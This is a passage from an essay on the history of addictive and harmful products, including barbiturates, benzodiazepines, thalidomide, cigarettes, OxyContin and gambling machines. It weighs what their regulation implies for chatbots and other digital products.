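In 1960 Australia made barbiturates easier to get under its Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, which subsidises medicines. Suicides by poisoning rose sharply over the next few years. According to AIHW's *Deaths by suicide over time*, a compilation of official statistics, the rate among women rose from about 2 per 100,000 for most of the first half of the century to 8.4 in 1967. The rate among men more than doubled in the 1960s. Suicides by other methods did not fall by a similar amount, so these were mostly additional deaths.

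In July 1967 the government cut the limit on a prescription from 50 tablets with two repeats to 25 tablets with no repeats. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that suicides involving drugs fell from 10.1 to 7.3 per 100,000 between 1966 and 1970. The total suicide rate fell from 15.2 to 12.4. Drug suicides account for almost the whole fall, since the rate for all other methods stayed at about 5.1.

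This is good evidence that supply mattered, although the study had no control group. Oliver and Hetzel, whose original 1972 analysis is summarised in the *Oxford Textbook of Suicidology and Suicide Prevention*, found that deaths of undetermined cause also fell after the restriction, so coroners had not simply put suicides in another category. The evidence strongly suggested that barbiturates were to blame rather than other sedatives, but they could not prove it.

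The suicide rate among women rose much less in the United States than in Australia, although Americans also had plenty of barbiturates. Ma, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of suicide rates in the USA and Australia*, found that the rate, counting all methods, peaked at 15.6 per 100,000 among Australian women in 1967 and at 9.2 among American women in 1971. They note that the United States had restricted barbiturates to prescription in 1951, and they suggest that Australia's subsidy may have widened access to medicines in general.

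Supply seems to have mattered in America too, because barbiturate suicides rose and fell with sales between 1960 and 1974. Something else must have made the Australian toll so much worse. Price and prescription size are plausible explanations, but nobody has tested them.

Japan's experience shows how laws can get too much credit. The government began to require prescriptions for barbiturates in 1961, and suicides with sedatives had almost disappeared by 1980. But those suicides had started to fall in 1958, and suicides by other methods had been falling since 1955.

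Many of the Australians who died may never have been addicted. Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive, so it matters how much of a drug is in the house during a crisis. Smaller packets reduced that amount but would have done little for addicts, who could visit another doctor. Digital products may also need separate remedies for sudden harm and for compulsive use. For example, teaching a chatbot to respond well to a suicidal user would not make it easier for other users to stop using it.

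### Librium, Valium and the safe alternative

Doctors knew barbiturates were dangerous well before they had anything better. *The Use and Misuse of Sedatives and Hypnotic Drugs*, a British article from the 1950s, described barbiturates as under suspicion but found no real alternative to them. Librium arrived in 1960 and Valium in 1963. Both are benzodiazepines, which calm people by strengthening the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical messenger.

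The great advantage of benzodiazepines was their safety in overdose. Barbiturates can kill at ten times the usual dose, whereas a lethal dose of benzodiazepines is more than 100 times the usual one, according to Guina and Merrill (2018) in *Benzodiazepines I*. The new drugs also seemed to work very well. In *A Controlled Study of Diazepam in Psychiatric Outpatients*, an early trial of Valium, the author judged the results good or excellent in 95 percent of patients.

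The first warning came from Hollister, Motzenbecker and Dean (1961), whose *Withdrawal Reactions from Chlordiazepoxide ("Librium")* described what could happen when patients stopped taking the drug. They submitted the paper in August 1960, the year the drug was approved. Casari, Metastasio and colleagues (2022), in *Addiction of High Dose of Benzodiazepine*, write that researchers had also reported tolerance by 1961. They say that enthusiasm for a replacement for barbiturates "covered" these and other reports over the next two decades. Many prescribers came to believe that benzodiazepines carried no risk of dependence. By the 1970s, these drugs were the most commonly prescribed medicines in the world.

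In 1966 the US FDA issued an order to list Librium and Valium as depressants with a potential for abuse (Third Circuit, 1972). Their manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, challenged federal control, and the case was still before the Third Circuit appeals court seven years later (*Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc. v. Kleindienst*, 1973). The government did not restrict benzodiazepines until 1975.

Controlled trials in the 1980s confirmed that even normal doses could cause dependence, and in 1988 British guidance told doctors to prescribe the drugs for only two to four weeks. *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs* (Oldenhof, Anderson-Wurf and colleagues, 2019) reports that the advice had little effect because long-term use was already well established. American use began to decline slowly in the mid-1980s, helped by the growing evidence of harm and later by new antidepressants. If that decline marks the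 start of effective control, the delay was about 25 years. American use rose again between 1999 and 2014.

### Why low toxicity can hide dependence

When a drug kills its users, coroners and hospitals notice. Barbiturates accounted for about a quarter of poisoning admissions to American general hospitals, so the problem was hard to overlook even when individual doctors denied it. But someone dependent on Valium could take one or two tablets a day for ten years without ever needing an ambulance or looking like an addict to their doctor or themselves. Oldenhof and colleagues note that people often become dependent on benzodiazepines such as Valium at low doses that never increase.

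Withdrawal was also easy to misread, because it causes anxiety and sleeplessness, the complaints the pills were meant to treat. In the early Valium trial, 60 of the patients were secretly switched to an identical placebo. After a month, 30 of them were definitely worse, 21 had not changed and nine had kept their gains. The drug's benefits probably explain part of this result, but some of the patients who got worse may have been in withdrawal.

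Some of the patients who got worse in the Valium trial may have been in withdrawal. In a later double-blind trial, *Rebound anxiety in anxious patients after abrupt withdrawal of benzodiazepine treatment*, 16 patients stopped abruptly after only four weeks on a benzodiazepine, and seven of them became at least 10 percent more anxious than before treatment. None of the 14 who stopped gradually did. A patient who felt terrible without her pills could easily conclude that she needed them, and her doctor could agree.

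Low toxicity also encourages wider use. In the formula from the first section, *N* × *t* × *h*, a safer drug lowers *h*, the harm to each addicted person. But if doctors then prescribe it to many more people, *N* rises and cancels some of the gain. Casari and colleagues estimate that between 2 and 7.5 percent of people in developed countries use benzodiazepines long-term.

The new drugs were still an improvement, because a patient who took too many was much more likely to survive. That advantage shrinks when people combine them with other depressants. Krieger (2025), in *Benzos (as) needed*, reports that American overdose deaths involving benzodiazepines rose from 0.58 to 3.07 per 100,000 adults between 1996 and 2013. Benzodiazepines alone rarely caused these deaths, which usually also involved opioids or alcohol.

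Experts still disagree about how common addiction is among patients. Krieger cites a Danish study of 950,767 people who took benzodiazepines or closely related sleeping pills. Only 15 percent used them for a year or more, and 7 percent went above the recommended dose. These numbers are evidence against the idea that most patients lose control. They are weaker evidence against physical dependence, which can develop without a rising dose. Some psychiatrists think alarm about the drugs has gone too far, and there is evidence that patients who lose their prescriptions often turn to alcohol, which is more dangerous.

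A technology company could repeat the mistake doctors made with Valium by judging a product mainly against something worse. A chatbot that never gives dangerous advice is better than one that does, but people may still find it hard to stop using it. With fewer disasters to report, that problem could also take longer to notice.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German firm Grünenthal promoted thalidomide as a safe sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time the firm withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, the drug had injured thousands of babies around the world, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. The FDA had never approved it, so the United States had relatively few cases.

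Thalidomide could cause severe malformations in a child whose mother had taken it only briefly in early pregnancy, so the injuries did not depend on craving or compulsive use.

The scandal helped to get a stricter drug law through Congress in 1962. Since 1938, companies had needed to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under the 1962 amendments they also had to show that it worked, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). The FDA could refuse a drug that failed either test, and it could suspend approval of a drug already on sale.

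Thalidomide led to a requirement that drugs be shown to work, although it did work as a sedative and the problem was that it was unsafe. The new requirement was also a poor defence against amphetamine and Valium, because amphetamine does keep people awake and Valium does calm them. A drug that brings quick, noticeable relief tends to do well in a short trial, and that relief also gives people a reason to take another dose. An efficacy requirement can therefore be easy for an addictive drug to meet.

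Congress had considered a more direct remedy. Fort describes proposals from 1962 that would have let only registered manufacturers, pharmacists, doctors and certain others make or handle barbiturates and amphetamines. They would have had to keep detailed records for three years and open them to inspectors. The associations representing drug manufacturers, retail pharmacists and doctors opposed the plan in whole or in part. They argued, among other things, that Congress had not studied the matter enough, although it had been holding hearings since 1955. Congress dropped the provisions and did not pass special controls on these drugs until 1965.

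Even those provisions were aimed mostly at pills diverted from the legal supply chain. Doctors were harder to prosecute than pharmacists. Between July 1949 and April 1962, federal prosecutors won 1,900 convictions in cases of illegal sales by retail pharmacists, but only 20 in cases against physicians. The efficacy rule did not change this, because it governed which drugs a company could sell, not how many patients a doctor could give them to.

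### Thalidomide as a precedent for AI

Paweł Szczęsny, in *Thalidomide and Mental Health AI Tools*, applies this history to chatbots used for emotional support. He argues that thalidomide was effective for its original purpose and that its harm appeared only after many people had taken it. Defenders of AI mental health tools likewise point to studies of short-term benefit. Szczęsny cites an assessment by Stanford Medicine and Common Sense Media, which found that chatbots handled brief, scripted exchanges about suicide but did far worse in long conversations like those teenagers actually have. He wants such tools to go through clinical trials and regulatory approval before vulnerable people use them.

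Newer models may handle those conversations better, but the case for testing doesn't depend on one set of results. A ten-minute test of a chatbot can't reveal the effects of weeks of use, just as a trial of thalidomide in adults who weren't pregnant could not have revealed its effects on a foetus. Tests have to include the people and conditions most likely to produce harm.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to detecting harm after release. Thalidomide caused malformations so unusual that doctors noticed them within a few years. Depression, loneliness and poor sleep are common and have many causes, so a chatbot that made them somewhat more common could escape notice for much longer, which makes testing before release more important for chatbots.

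The thalidomide case doesn't help us judge whether chatbots are addictive, and Szczęsny doesn't claim that it does. His examples are of chatbots responding badly to people in distress. A company could correct all of these responses, show in a trial that its users felt less anxious, and still have a product that many users struggled to give up. Valium is the better precedent for that risk. A trial that only measures whether users feel better could miss it, so researchers would also have to take the chatbot away for a while and see how users coped, as in the rebound study of benzodiazepines.

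## Cigarettes and OxyContin

Cigarettes and OxyContin killed far more people than amphetamine and Valium ever did. Smoking still causes about 480,000 deaths a year in the United States, by the usual federal estimate. OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, helped start a crisis in which overdoses killed more than 111,000 Americans in twelve months at its peak. Both products were legal, and their makers played down the risk of addiction. Smoking kills more people than opioids do, but it kills slowly, through disease, while an opioid overdose can kill in minutes.

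### How cigarettes deliver nicotine

People used tobacco for centuries before lung cancer became common. Smoke from pipes and cigars is harsh and alkaline, so most people hold it in the mouth, where nicotine passes slowly into the blood. Cigarette makers used heat-cured tobacco, which gives a milder smoke that people can inhale. Nicotine then reaches the brain in about 10 to 20 seconds. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each gets 200 doses, and a reward that follows an action so quickly is especially likely to make it a habit.

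The companies kept refining the product. They controlled how much nicotine each brand delivered, and some added ammonia compounds, which leave more of the nicotine in a form that evaporates easily. The effect of this is unclear, because the lungs absorb nearly all the nicotine that reaches them. "Light" cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that let in air, so testing machines recorded little tar. Smokers drew harder or covered the holes with their fingers, and got about as much nicotine as before.

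Nicotine keeps people smoking, but tar and toxic gases in the smoke cause most of the deaths from smoking. Nicotine gum is therefore far less dangerous than cigarettes, even though some people chew it for years.

### What the companies knew and denied

Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1953 researchers produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies then agreed on a joint publicity campaign. In January 1954 they told newspaper readers across the country that there was no proof cigarettes caused cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that the company sold an addictive drug. As late as 1994, the chief executives of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

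In January 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report based on more than 7,000 articles. Its expert committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker was nine or ten times as likely to develop it as a non-smoker. But the committee classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, much the same mistake doctors had made with amphetamine. The Surgeon General did not reverse that judgement until 1988.

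Americans began to smoke less soon after the report, about 14 years after the studies of 1950. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, and the share of adults who smoke has fallen from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 10 percent. But the American death rate from lung cancer kept rising until about 1990, because the disease usually follows decades of smoking.

### The 1998 settlement and today's toll

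The tobacco companies' largest legal defeat came in 1998, when 52 attorneys general of states and territories signed a settlement with the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. Moses describes the settlement in *The "Big" Blueprint*, a comparison of tobacco and technology regulation. The main companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to give up much of their advertising. They raised prices to cover the payments, and the higher prices discouraged smoking. Cigarette consumption fell by nearly half between 1998 and 2019, but it had already been falling for decades, so the settlement explains only part of the decline.

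In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had also broken racketeering law. The judge ruled that they had deliberately marketed to people under 21 to recruit "replacement smokers", since no more than 5 percent of smokers start after age 24. Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco, including the power to regulate nicotine levels, until 2009, which was 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

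Cigarettes kill an estimated 480,000 Americans a year, including about 41,000 who die from secondhand smoke. The estimate uses data from the 2000s, when more people smoked, but deaths lag so far behind smoking that the current number may not be much lower. The World Health Organization puts the global toll at more than 7 million a year. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year.

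### A painkiller with a safety claim

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in January 1996. The pill contained a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid somewhat stronger than morphine, and released it over 12 hours. The FDA allowed the label to say that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The theory had some merit, because cigarettes show how much the speed of a drug's delivery affects addiction. But anyone who crushed or dissolved the pill got the whole dose at once. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the label's claim became central to Purdue's marketing.

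Companies had made similar promises before. In *When Innovation Goes Wrong*, Cutler and Glaeser (2021) describe a cycle in which someone introduces a supposedly safer opioid, users discover that it is as addictive as the old ones, and people forget the lesson before the next one appears. The chemist who isolated morphine in 1804 thought it was safe and became addicted to it. In 1900 a Boston medical journal told doctors that heroin was not habit-forming. Many doctors in the 1990s still accepted the claim, even though this history was available to them.

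Purdue marketed OxyContin to family doctors for long-term non-cancer pain, a market that opioid makers had barely touched. In its sales material, Purdue used a 100-word letter published in a medical journal in 1980 to support its claim that the risk of addiction was "much less than one percent". The upper figure from Szalavitz and colleagues is about 8 percent. Between 1996 and 2001, Purdue doubled its sales force, and annual OxyContin prescriptions rose from 316,786 to 7.2 million. Revenue grew from $48 million in 1996 to $3.1 billion in 2010.

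The company ranked doctors by how many opioids they prescribed and sent its sales representatives mainly to the top 10 to 30 percent. This resembles Courtwright's account of industries that depend on their heaviest customers, except that here those customers were doctors. Heavy prescribing brought more sales visits, which encouraged still more prescribing. A recommendation system can create a similar loop without a sales force by showing people more of what they already watch.

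Purdue paid more than $600 million in 2007 over misleading advertising and agreed to an $8.3 billion settlement in 2020, after filing for bankruptcy. Colliander (2026) reported in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid, that a judge refused in October 2026 to halt the sale of a Connecticut mansion belonging to Richard Sackler, a former head of Purdue. The proceeds will go towards a $7.4 billion settlement, most of which the Sackler family is paying.

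### How many deaths OxyContin caused

OxyContin went on sale nationwide in 1996, while doctors were prescribing more opioids of every kind, so simply comparing deaths before and after can't isolate its effect. Alpert and colleagues found a better comparison in Purdue documents that courts had unsealed.

In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had "triplicate" programmes. Doctors in these states had to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines on a special form with three copies. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In focus groups before OxyContin's launch, doctors in triplicate states expected to prescribe it rarely if at all, and the researchers advised Purdue to promote it only in other states. By 2000, those other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as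 much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states.

Alpert and colleagues then compared how overdose deaths changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If the death rate rose by *a* in the other states and by *b* in the triplicate states, the estimated effect of greater exposure to OxyContin is *a* − *b*. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. They had followed similar ones before 1996, when the triplicate states had the higher death rates. Within a few years of the launch the order reversed, and the gap kept growing:

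| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

From these results they estimate that the other states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had been triplicate states at the launch. They also extrapolate to a country with no OxyContin, and conclude that the drug explains 79 percent of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. This figure is much higher than the 34 percent partly because it is a share of the increase rather than of all overdose deaths.

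Several checks support the main finding. Shipments of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that did not then require the special form, were nearly identical in the two groups. Indiana and Michigan had abolished their triplicate programmes in 1994, just before OxyContin's launch, and their overdose deaths rose as fast as in states that had never had one. That suggests Purdue's marketing mattered more than any cautious habits that remained from using the forms. When Alpert and colleagues tried other combinations of five states, none had such low growth in all three periods.

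The economist Robert Kaestner argued in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* (2023) that conceptual and empirical problems make the evidence largely uninformative about OxyContin's role. In his view, the drug caused some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. There were also only five triplicate states, and Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing. They had to infer it from the documents and from payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, which were 44 to 71 percent higher per person outside the triplicate states.

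The hydrocodone comparison answers part of Kaestner's objection, because general enthusiasm for opioids would not explain why the two groups differed only on oxycodone. The 79 percent figure is much less certain, because it depends on a hypothetical country without OxyContin, and every state had the drug. OxyContin probably caused a large share of the extra deaths where Purdue promoted it hardest, but its share of the national total is uncertain. None of these estimates subtracts the benefit to patients whose pain the drug relieved.

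Cutler and Glaeser found that changes in pain, depression, despair and social isolation could explain only a small part of the rise in opioid use and deaths. Opioid shipments grew far more, from about three days of typical use per American adult in 1997 to 20 days in 2011. Most of the growth in prescriptions came from existing patients receiving more of them, and only a quarter came from new patients. Cutler was an expert witness for counties suing the opioid industry, which is a reason for some caution, although the shipment figures come from the Drug Enforcement Administration.

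### The 2010 reformulation

In August 2010 Purdue sensibly replaced OxyContin with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising that month and heroin deaths began to climb the next. The increase was larger in places where heroin and opioids had already been easier to get. Overall, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

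Two of these economists also worked on the study of triplicate states, which shows a similar pattern. States with more OxyContin had faster growth in heroin deaths after 2010, and later in deaths from fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid that dealers mixed into the heroin supply. The new, harder-to-abuse pill clearly did not rescue people who were already addicted. It may have had benefits that came later, since total deaths don't show how many people it kept from starting.

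Most amphetamine users had not turned to a black market when quotas cut the legal supply. Opioid users had stronger reasons to look for a substitute, because stopping made them physically ill. They could also find one easily, because heroin prices had fallen by more than 80 percent between 1981 and 2001. Whether a restriction works therefore depends on how hard it is for the heaviest users to stop and on what else they can get. If one company's chatbot were limited, most users might spend their evenings differently, while the most attached might switch to a less careful competitor.

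### Overdose deaths at the peak and now

American overdose deaths have fallen steeply since 2023. The peak in the table is a provisional 12-month count from *Overdose deaths fell to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, CDC says* (Washington Examiner, 2026). *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure comes from *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year* (Becker's Behavioral Health), and the latest figure comes from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026).

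| Period | Overdose deaths, all drugs |
|---|---|
| 12-month peak, 2023 | more than 111,000 |
| 2023 | 105,007 |
| 2024 | 79,384 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 69,973 |
| 12 months to March 2026 (provisional) | 67,798 |

Illegal fentanyl now accounts for far more of these deaths than any prescription pill. The CDC attributes the fall in deaths to wider access to naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), more treatment, and changes in the illegal supply. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that the CDC has not worked out how much each contributed. Deaths still rose in 430 counties.

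The decline could also reverse. Tanz and colleagues report that fentanyl concentrations in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59.3 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4 percent over the next two years, to about 50 percent above their early 2023 level.

Reports of widespread OxyContin abuse had appeared by 2000. Legal opioid prescriptions began to fall about 11 years later, and overdose deaths did not begin their sustained fall until 2023. Cigarette deaths also fell long after the product was brought under control, but that was because people who had quit smoking were still developing cancer, whereas opioid users had moved to more dangerous drugs.

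### Which route could a digital product follow?

A single cigarette does no measurable harm to most people, but decades of smoking harm nearly everyone. A study that followed British doctors from 1951 found that lifelong smokers died about ten years early on average, and that smoking killed at least half of them. Opioids do less direct damage to the body. As Cutler and Glaeser point out, most of their long-term harm comes through tolerance and addiction, which lead people to take larger doses and turn to illegal supplies. They cite an estimate that a lethal dose of injected heroin is only six times an effective one. A lethal dose of barbiturates was about ten times an effective one.

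An app can't stop a person's breathing as fentanyl can, but it could contribute to other sudden deaths, such as suicides, car crashes and accidents during stunts filmed for an audience. Moses attributes 12 percent of fatal crashes in 2022 to drivers distracted by phones. That seems to be a misreading, because in federal statistics distraction of all kinds is a factor in about 8 percent of fatal crashes, and phones in about an eighth of those. Police record hundreds of fatal crashes involving phone distraction a year, though they probably miss many. Such deaths can also happen without addiction.

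The slow route is easier to imagine. Suppose a billion people use a product that leaves them with less sleep, exercise and company, and this raises each user's risk of dying in a given year by one in 10,000. The product would then cause 100,000 deaths a year worldwide. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any digital product has such an effect. But neither a user nor a doctor would notice a risk that small, and it could still cause about as many deaths as a drug crisis.

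Harm from AI-driven products would also be much harder to prove than harm from smoking. Smokers are ten times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer, so even a crude study will find the difference. A small rise in a common illness such as depression is easier to miss. People who are already depressed may spend more time online, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. And in many countries, so few young people avoid social media that researchers have no good comparison group.

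A cigarette combines an addictive drug with poisonous smoke. A feed or chatbot might be as hard to give up as cigarettes but do nothing as harmful as the smoke does, in which case nicotine gum would be the better comparison. Anyone who calls it a digital cigarette has to identify what harms users, such as lost sleep, and show how much damage it does over years of use.

### The tobacco comparison in court

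Lawyers and politicians have already adopted the comparison. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users. Moses thinks the suits deliberately echo those against tobacco companies. In both, the plaintiffs accuse firms of pursuing young people as lifelong customers, adjusting the product to keep them and denying dangers they knew about. The New Mexico complaint, which Moses examines most closely, cites features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and disappearing posts in place of nicotine levels. After a jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, Senator Ed Markey said Big Tech's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived, as Stan reported.

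AI companies now face similar cases. By June 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 20 lawsuits. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. These allegations concern sudden harm to particular people, which is very different from lung disease in millions of smokers. Even if a court found OpenAI responsible for all of those deaths, that would not show whether ordinary users are addicted or being slowly harmed.

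The comparison works best for corporate conduct. If a company's own research showed that a feature made teenagers use its product compulsively, and the company denied it in public, it would be committing the same kind of wrong as the tobacco firms, even if the injury were smaller. Internal documents can establish what executives knew but not how harmful the product is, which for tobacco took decades of research on smokers and non-smokers.

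Moses also compares symptoms and finds that heavy internet use and smoking are both associated with anxiety, depression and poor sleep. This is weak evidence of a shared addiction, because unemployment and chronic pain are also associated with all three. Moses accepts that social media is not inherently carcinogenic and has benefits, and concludes that tobacco law should inspire technology regulation without serving as a template. Some tobacco laws, such as limits on advertising to children, would transfer easily. But tobacco regulators could aim to end smoking entirely, knowing that almost everyone who quit would be better off. Regulators of social media and chatbots would first have to work out which uses to discourage, and for whom.

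## Gambling machines and online betting

Gambling is the best evidence that addiction doesn't require a drug. Slot machines, unlike amphetamine, Valium, cigarettes and OxyContin, contain no drug, yet some people play them for two days at a stretch, lose a whole pay cheque and come back. Gambling is also a close precedent for AI-driven products, because much betting now happens on phones, through software that records what each customer does.

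### How a slot machine works on a player

Old mechanical slot machines had spinning reels and one line on which the symbols had to match. In *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll (2012) describes their replacement, a networked computer with 1,200 or more parts that up to 300 people help design. When the player presses a button, a random-number program determines the result immediately, and the reels on the screen only display it.

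Gambling machines pay out unpredictably. If each spin has a one in ten chance of paying something, the average wait is ten spins, but the chance on the next spin is still one in ten even after 30 losses in a row. The player can therefore never tell from a losing streak that the prizes have stopped. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals work fast for food that comes after a varying number of responses, and persist long after it stops coming. Animals that have received food for every response give up much sooner.

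Play is also fast. A quick player can make 1,200 spins an hour, or one every three seconds. In ten minutes, this player gets as many results as a pack-a-day smoker gets puffs in a day. This speed makes small bets expensive. If a player makes *n* spins an hour at a stake of *s*, and the machine returns a share *r* of the money, the expected loss per hour is *n* × *s* × (1 − *r*). At 50 cents a spin and a 90 percent return, a player making 1,200 spins an hour loses an average of five cents per spin, or $60 an hour.

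In a near miss on a slot machine, two jackpot symbols land on the line and the third stops just above or below it. In games of skill, near misses can help players improve. *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* gives the example of someone who throws a ball of paper at a bin, hits the rim and adjusts the next throw. On a slot machine, a near miss doesn't help predict the next spin. Chance alone would produce some near misses, but designers can add more by giving the program many ways to stop beside the jackpot symbol and few ways to stop on it.

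Modern machines also let people bet on many lines at once, so a player can win on some lines and still lose money overall. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a player who bets five credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in all, and gets 30 back. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays much the same lights and music as for a real win.

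Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of near misses and losses disguised as wins. Ten of the 11 studies that measured skin sweating, a sign of arousal, found a strong response to near misses. Nine found that near misses affected people's desire to play or how long they kept playing. Players in several studies found near misses unpleasant, so a near miss can increase the desire to play without giving any pleasure. Losses disguised as wins made people overestimate how much they were winning. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played a negative sound after these losses. Players' pauses before the next spin then became more like their pauses after an ordinary loss.

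Most of the near-miss studies used simulated machines, and two found that players couldn't distinguish between machines with different rates of near misses. The experiments show that these features excite people and can prolong a session, but they fall far short of showing that the features cause addiction. The Australian state of Queensland has nonetheless banned deliberate near misses.

### Players who aren't trying to win

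In the late 1990s, Schüll moved to Las Vegas, where she interviewed gamblers and executives and worked in an addiction treatment programme. One of the gamblers was Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk who had started on a handheld video poker game. She later spent entire pay cheques in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep gambling. Mollie told Schüll that she had stopped caring about winning and played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters". When she won, she put the money back into the machine.

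In MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, Schüll said jackpots irritated another woman because she had to wait while the credits went up. The gamblers Schüll met understood their odds. At a trade show, industry speakers discussed how to give customers more "time-on-device", which firms now call engagement. Designers talked about profits and distanced themselves from the effects of their machines, but Schüll didn't find them plotting to addict people.

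Schüll's interviews describe what compulsive play feels like, but they can't show how common it is or whether the machines caused it. People with depression seem more drawn to machines than to other gambling, so some of her players might have found another escape if machines hadn't been available. But Barton and colleagues cite studies in which machine gamblers went from their first bets to seeking treatment much faster than other gamblers. That would be expected if machines are more addictive, although it could also happen if they attract people who are already in trouble. The trade body for American casinos has argued that problem gambling hasn't become more common since the 1970s, despite the spread of machines. Both sides could be partly right if machines mostly cause vulnerable people to develop problems sooner and make it harder for them to stop.

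### How many gamblers have a disorder

In October 2024, the Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling, a panel of international experts, estimated that 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problematic gambling, according to UNSW's *Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (2024). That is about 1.4 percent of all adults. *Associations Between Coping Strategies and Gambling Disorders in University Students* reports that 46.2 percent of adults gamble in a given year, so about 3 percent of gamblers are affected.

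The rate of gambling disorder depends heavily on the product. The commission estimated that the disorder could affect 15.8 percent of adults who use online casinos or slots and 8.9 percent of those who bet on sports. The casino and slots figure is about five times the rate among gamblers in general. Among adolescents, the estimates were 26.4 percent for online casinos or slots and 16.3 percent for sports betting.

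These figures overstate the transition rate because they leave out people who tried an online casino once and never went back. They also include people whose problem began with another form of gambling and who went online because they could gamble on a phone at any time. An online slot game may well be more addictive than a lottery ticket, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much.

### What legal sports betting did to household finances

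In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. States then legalised it at different times, so economists could use the difference-in-differences method from the OxyContin research to compare people in states that had just legalised it with people in states that hadn't yet. Such comparisons are rare in research on addiction.

*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used credit records from a sample of about 7 million Americans. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, combined credit records with spending from more than 80 million accounts. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) followed the bank and card transactions of 230,000 households.

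| Study | Main results |
|---|---|
| Hollenbeck and colleagues | Where online betting became legal, bankruptcy filings rose by as much as 25 to 30 percent after three to four years, and debt in collections rose by about 8 percent |
| Goss and Mangrum | Spending at online sportsbooks rose about tenfold, and the share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points from 10.7 percent |
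| Baker and colleagues | Each $1 of betting cut net investment by about $1, with the worst effects on households that were already short of money |

The effects on the whole population look small because few people bet regularly. Goss and Mangrum found that legalisation raised the share of the population depositing money with a sportsbook in a given quarter by only 3.1 percentage points. If all the extra late payments came from these additional depositors, their late-payment rate would have risen by about 10 percentage points. But surveys suggest that 10 to 15 percent of adults bet online over a year. If the extra late payments were spread across all of them, the group's rate would have risen by only 2 or 3 points. Goss and Mangrum warn that their own figure is rough.

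Unlike Hollenbeck and colleagues, Goss and Mangrum found no increase in bankruptcy, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. Hollenbeck and colleagues looked at the chance of a filing, which averaged 0.07 percent before legalisation. Goss and Mangrum counted everyone with a bankruptcy on their credit report, where it stays for years. That was about 3 percent of people. One extra filing per 10,000 people every quarter would raise that 3 percent by only about 0.1 percentage points in three years, which their study could easily miss.

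Other results are less stable. In the 2024 draft of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck and colleagues found that missed credit card payments fell after online betting became legal. They suggested that banks had protected themselves by lowering credit limits. In the journal version, missed card payments rose. The average effect of online betting on credit scores also grew, from under 3 points to about 12, although the later analysis measured only the effect of adding online betting where in-person betting was already legal. Because the result for missed payments changed direction between versions, it probably depends on choices in the analysis.

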